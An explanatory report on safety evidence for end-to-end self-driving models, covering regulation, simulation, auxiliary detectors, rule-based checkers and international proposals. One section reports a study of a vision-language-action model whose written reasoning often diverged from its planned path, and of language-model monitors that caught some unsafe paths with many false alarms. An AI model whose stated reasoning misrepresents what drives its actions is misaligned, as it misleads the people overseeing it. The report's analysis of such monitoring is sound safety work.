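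In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after a vehicle is on sale. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that NHTSA's binding standards do not explicitly address driverless systems. The United States voted for GTR 26, and under the process described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should begin the process of incorporating all or part of an adopted GTR or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The law requires these to be stated in objective terms, so NHTSA cannot simply copy the "competent and careful" benchmark. It is also revising its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones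 and testing, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. For now, a manufacturer can release a car that meets the existing standards without showing NHTSA any evidence that it detects pedestrians in fog. NHTSA would usually learn of a weakness in detecting them from a crash report. It received 517 reports of crashes involving an ADS between June and December 2025.

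## End-to-end driving models, in which perception cannot be tested alone

Regulators can demand evidence of how well a car detects pedestrians in fog, such as the distance at which it detects them. This evidence is easiest to supply if the car contains a detector. An end-to-end model may not have one, because engineers train a single model to turn sensor data into a driving path or control commands. The model can drive without producing a bounding box, an object class or a confidence score.

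### From camera images to a path

In conventional self-driving software, perception gives planning a list of objects. An end-to-end model passes on numerical features instead. It typically cuts each camera image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines these lists across cameras and over time. Its last layers convert the result into a path, usually a series of points where the car should be over the next few seconds.

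The simplest way to train such a model is imitation. For each recorded moment the model predicts a path, and training reduces the distance between that path and the one a human drove:

loss = (1/H) Σ ‖pₖ − qₖ‖²

Here pₖ is the predicted position at step k, qₖ is the driver's position, and H is the number of steps. The formula does not refer to stop signs. A model that learns to stop at them does so by imitating the drivers in the recordings, and it might instead learn to stop when the car in front stops, or at junctions of a certain shape. The average loss is a poor check on this because the errors can be rare. If one recording in 1,000 contains a stop sign and the model ignores one sign in 20, it makes this error in only one recording in 20,000.

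### Written reasoning and the demand for computing

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model, so it can write text as well as plan a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied one, NVIDIA's openly available Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It first writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

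The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts interpretability among the advantages of these models, but lists matching their reasoning to the car's control as an unsolved problem. Language models also introduce their own errors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a driving model may hallucinate objects or misread traffic, which could lead to needless braking or a missed pedestrian.

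If such a model has 10 billion parameters, it performs about 20 billion operations for each piece of input, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. If the camera images amount to 3,000 pieces and the car needs ten paths a second, reading the images takes roughly 600 TOPS, or 60% of Thor's 8-bit peak.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can write. It produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch all the parameters from memory, which take up 10 gigabytes at 8 bits each. At Thor's 273 gigabytes a second, each fetch takes 37 milliseconds, so an explanation of 20 pieces takes 0.73 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels ten metres. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would halve the delay to about 0.37 seconds, but a model that produces ten paths a second has only 0.1 seconds for each.

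*AutoMoT* (2026) describes running reasoning and control at the same rate as impractical in real driving, and proposes a model that runs them at different rates. This makes safety checks harder, because if the model writes one explanation a second, a car at 50 km/h can be 14 metres past the scene that the latest explanation describes.

### What happens to the stop-sign requirement

Hawkins required the stop-sign detector to find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. A purely end-to-end model has no detection output to count, so engineers can notice a missed sign only when the car fails to stop.

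A correct stop is also weak evidence that the model recognised the sign. If other traffic would have made the car stop at 60% of stop signs anyway, only the remaining 40% of encounters test recognition. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would then take about 7,500 encounters instead of 3,000.

The loss is greater for safety arguments that combine measurements of several parts. In a hypothetical example from BMW, engineers measure three sensors separately and need about 1,000 encounters instead of 100,000. A single model has no separate miss rates to combine, so engineers would need 100,000 encounters again.

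On the other hand, a requirement on driving can be more directly related to the danger. "The car stops before the line at all but one in 10,000 stop signs" covers errors in tracking and planning too. It also closes the gap in Hawkins's requirement, which a detector could meet even if it never detected 5% of signs.

### Auxiliary detection outputs

Engineers can recover some intermediate evidence by adding an output that detects objects from the same features the model uses to plan its path. They train this output on labelled boxes and can then apply the 95% requirement to it.

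An end-to-end model's path does not have to depend on the objects it reports. The auxiliary output may report a stop sign that has no effect on the path, or miss one where the car stops correctly. In SparseDrive, which both detects objects and plans, retraining reduced collisions even though the standard detection score fell slightly.

To test whether a model plans to stop because of the stop sign it reports, engineers can erase the sign from a recording. The model should then no longer report the sign, and it should plan to drive on. If it still plans to stop, it was responding to something else, and the detection output did not show why it planned to stop. The result has to hold across many junctions, because a model can use the sign at one and the car ahead at another.

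### Simulation that responds to the car

Replaying recorded images is an open-loop test, in which the path the model chooses does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along that path and produces the images its cameras would capture from there.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters for small errors that build up. If a model points the car one degree too far left at 72 km/h, the car is 70 centimetres off course after two seconds. An open-loop test never shows the model the view from that position, because every new image comes from where the human driver was. A closed-loop test shows whether the model corrects the error or drifts into the next lane.

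NVIDIA uses both kinds of test. For closed-loop tests, it uses neural networks to reconstruct recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes that react to the car. Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 117 hazardous or unusual simulated scenes and confirmed 15 cases in which it wrote a sound explanation but planned an unsafe path. They picked these cases by hand, so the count shows that the method can find failures but not how often they occur.

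Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical. If each approach to a stop sign lasts 20 seconds, 100 computers running in real time can simulate 300,000 approaches in 17 hours. But if all the approaches take place at the same 500 reconstructed junctions, they provide little evidence about a junction with an unusual layout.

Reconstructed images also tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route, which happens when a model fails. Because engineers cannot compare missed detections for an end-to-end model, they can check the simulation by giving the model the real and reconstructed images of the same moment and comparing the two paths it plans. The paths need to agree closely at stop signs as well as on ordinary roads.

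### Does the stated reasoning match the path?

Written explanations seem to give a readable account of what an end-to-end model responded to, which such a model otherwise lacks. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, along with the path that followed each one.

The researchers first judged the explanations without looking at the paths. They counted an explanation as reliable if the images supported its claims, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the reasons justified it. Only 100 of the 150 explanations were reliable, and 43 of the other 50 included a claim the images did not support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was really in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes. The researchers had chosen scenes for variety, so the one-third failure rate does not apply to everyday driving.

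They then compared the 100 reliable explanations with the paths:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the explanation | 2 | 72 |
| Path does not match | 7 | 19 |

The model's planned path therefore differed from what it had written in 26% of these cases. Of the mismatched paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. The 95% intervals are wide (about 12% to 48% and 0.3% to 9%) but do not overlap, so a mismatch probably indicates a higher risk that the path is unsafe.

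In a car, software would have to detect a mismatch between the plan and the path. Yu and colleagues used language models as judges, but these often misclassified a bend in the road as a manoeuvre. For example, one plan was to move left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right, but the car had moved 1.5 metres left relative to the lane's centre. When the researchers also gave the judges positions relative to the lane, the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching paths.

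The same monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. If that rate held in ordinary traffic, a car that plans ten paths a second would get about two false alarms every second. Opus 5.5 also ran in a data centre rather than onboard. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, caught the same seven unsafe paths but flagged 32 safe ones. The lane positions came from a detailed map, although end-to-end driving is attractive partly because it reduces the need for such maps.

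A more basic problem is that people removed the unreliable explanations before the monitor's main test. This excluded eight of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150. Nobody would do this sorting in a moving car. If the model reports a gap in traffic that does not exist and then steers into it, the explanation and the path agree even though the path is unsafe.

An explanation can also match the path without having influenced it. Yu and colleagues summarise several attempts to test this. One benchmark found that reasoning affects actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. In a human evaluation of Alpamayo models, further training often improved the paths while the explanations stayed the same or got worse. A third study disturbed the sensor data of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, and found that its paths changed 5.3 times as much when its written reasoning also changed.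 This is weaker evidence of influence, since a large disturbance could change both the reasoning and the path.

Explanations are therefore useful for finding suspicious cases during development. They are much too unreliable to replace a detection requirement in a safety case.

### A second stack or a rule-based checker

Running a testable system alongside the end-to-end model is the strategy with the clearest safety argument. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which has a Level 2 system, an end-to-end model does most of the driving and a conventional stack runs in parallel as a safeguard.

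NVIDIA's safety report describes a conventional stack in which more than 20 neural networks run at the same time, separately detecting obstacles, lane edges, traffic lights, stop signs and stop lines. Perception combines the results into a model of the surroundings, and planning scores possible paths through it. Engineers can apply a requirement for detecting stop signs to this stack even if the end-to-end model beside it has no detection output.

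As with separate sensor channels, the benefit of running both systems depends on how often they fail on the same sign, for example because they share cameras. Running both also increases the computing load.

A rule-based checker does less than a full stack. It does not plan a route through traffic but accepts or rejects the model's path. The best-known rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Mobileye's 2017 paper. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

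d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ the response time, a the most the car might accelerate during that time, b the braking it can count on, and B the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead. If both drive at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 29 metres. The checker rejects a path that brings the car closer than this and brakes instead.

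The calculation is easy to verify, but u and the actual distance come from perception. Even with a perfect formula, a checker cannot reject a path that hits a pedestrian it has not detected, or enforce a stop at a sign it has not read. Adding a checker therefore means adding back a separate detector, which must be fully tested.

Simple rules also miss much of what makes a path unsafe. Yu and colleagues tried a checker that raised an alarm if another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged only four of the nine unsafe paths, and it also flagged 33 of the 91 safe ones. Such a rule cannot detect that a path leads into a kerb, and it raises alarms constantly in dense traffic. A production checker would use more careful rules, but these figures are a reason to demand measurements of its performance too.

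Developers also have to decide how much authority to give the safeguard. If a checker rejects one path in 10,000 and the model plans ten a second, it intervenes about every 17 minutes. If the checker can only brake, some of those interventions will be dangerous. If it can replace any path that its own conventional software would not have chosen, the car drives no better than that software, and the end-to-end model adds little.

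Under ISO 26262's rules for splitting a requirement, a developer who leaves the model without an ASIL must assign the full ASIL D requirement to the checker. The checker must then prevent the hazard whatever path the model outputs.

### Testing the drive or testing its parts

Developers of end-to-end models argue that a system should be judged on the whole drive. The earlier cases are good evidence for this. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco each detected the pedestrian, and Waymo's cars recognised the school buses, so better detection scores would not have prevented those failures.

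A list of objects also discards information. "Pedestrian, 0.83" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone or waving the car through, whereas features can preserve such details for planning. NVIDIA makes the related argument that a unified model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles real-world situations more holistically.

Critics reply that whole-drive tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that driverless cars need. Their arithmetic is correct, and it applies equally to cars with a conventional stack. But the developers of those cars can supplement whole-drive tests with evidence about individual parts.

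Failures are also harder to trace in an end-to-end model. Investigators of the Tempe crash could reconstruct, to a tenth of a second, how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg and where it expected her to go. With a pure end-to-end model, they would have had only the sensor data and a series of paths. They could have edited the images, for instance by removing the bicycle, to see what changed the path, but that would have shown only what the model was sensitive to, without identifying a rule that engineers could correct.

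The developers' argument is a good reason to test whole drives for every kind of system, but not to drop intermediate evidence, because whole-drive and intermediate tests find different failures. For a Level 4 car, the most defensible design at present is an end-to-end model with a separately tested channel that can brake. Whole-drive tests then have to show that the model and the channel work well together, while the channel's own tests address the rare misses.

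### Proposals from Japan and China

UN Regulation 185 applies the same performance requirements to end-to-end models as to other driving systems. Japan has asked whether that is enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wrote in a paper dated 2 October 2026 that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic, and that they cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. It also raised concerns about black-box decisions, reproducibility and accident analysis.

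Reproducibility means that the model produces the same path again in the same situation. This can fail if the model chooses its words partly at random, or if the chip adds numbers in a different order. Investigators would need the exact software version, the settings that control any randomness, and the original sensor data. Eight high-definition cameras at 30 images a second produce about 1.5 gigabytes of uncompressed data a second, or 134 gigabytes in 90 seconds. Lossy compression makes storage practical, but it alters the pixels and could alter the path.

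Japan proposes no technical limits yet. Its paper suggests identifying the main issues and discussing them, along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, before considering amendments. Japan has an interest in making the technology work. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), a government plan from July, describes end-to-end models as able to drive in varied environments, but says that many of Japan's automated services are still trials.

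By mid-November, the UN group had listed no later paper on end-to-end systems. Its next session was due in The Hague in December, but the timetable for amendments matters more. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that in November Japan, China, the United States and four other parties asked the World Forum to authorise work on amendments, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Special UN provisions for end-to-end models are therefore unlikely to be binding before 2028.

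China is moving faster, though its measures are weaker. On 10 November 2026, its automotive standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles. One covers how to develop end-to-end models, and another covers how to test driving systems built on them. Others cover technical requirements for AI driving systems and AI risk assessment. The drafts are open for comment until 10 December.

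Chinese documents of this type are guidance, even in final form, and do not by themselves set conditions for selling a car. From July 2027, new Level 3 and Level 4 models with end-to-end software will have to pass the third-party tests under GB 44721, whether or not the guidance is ready.
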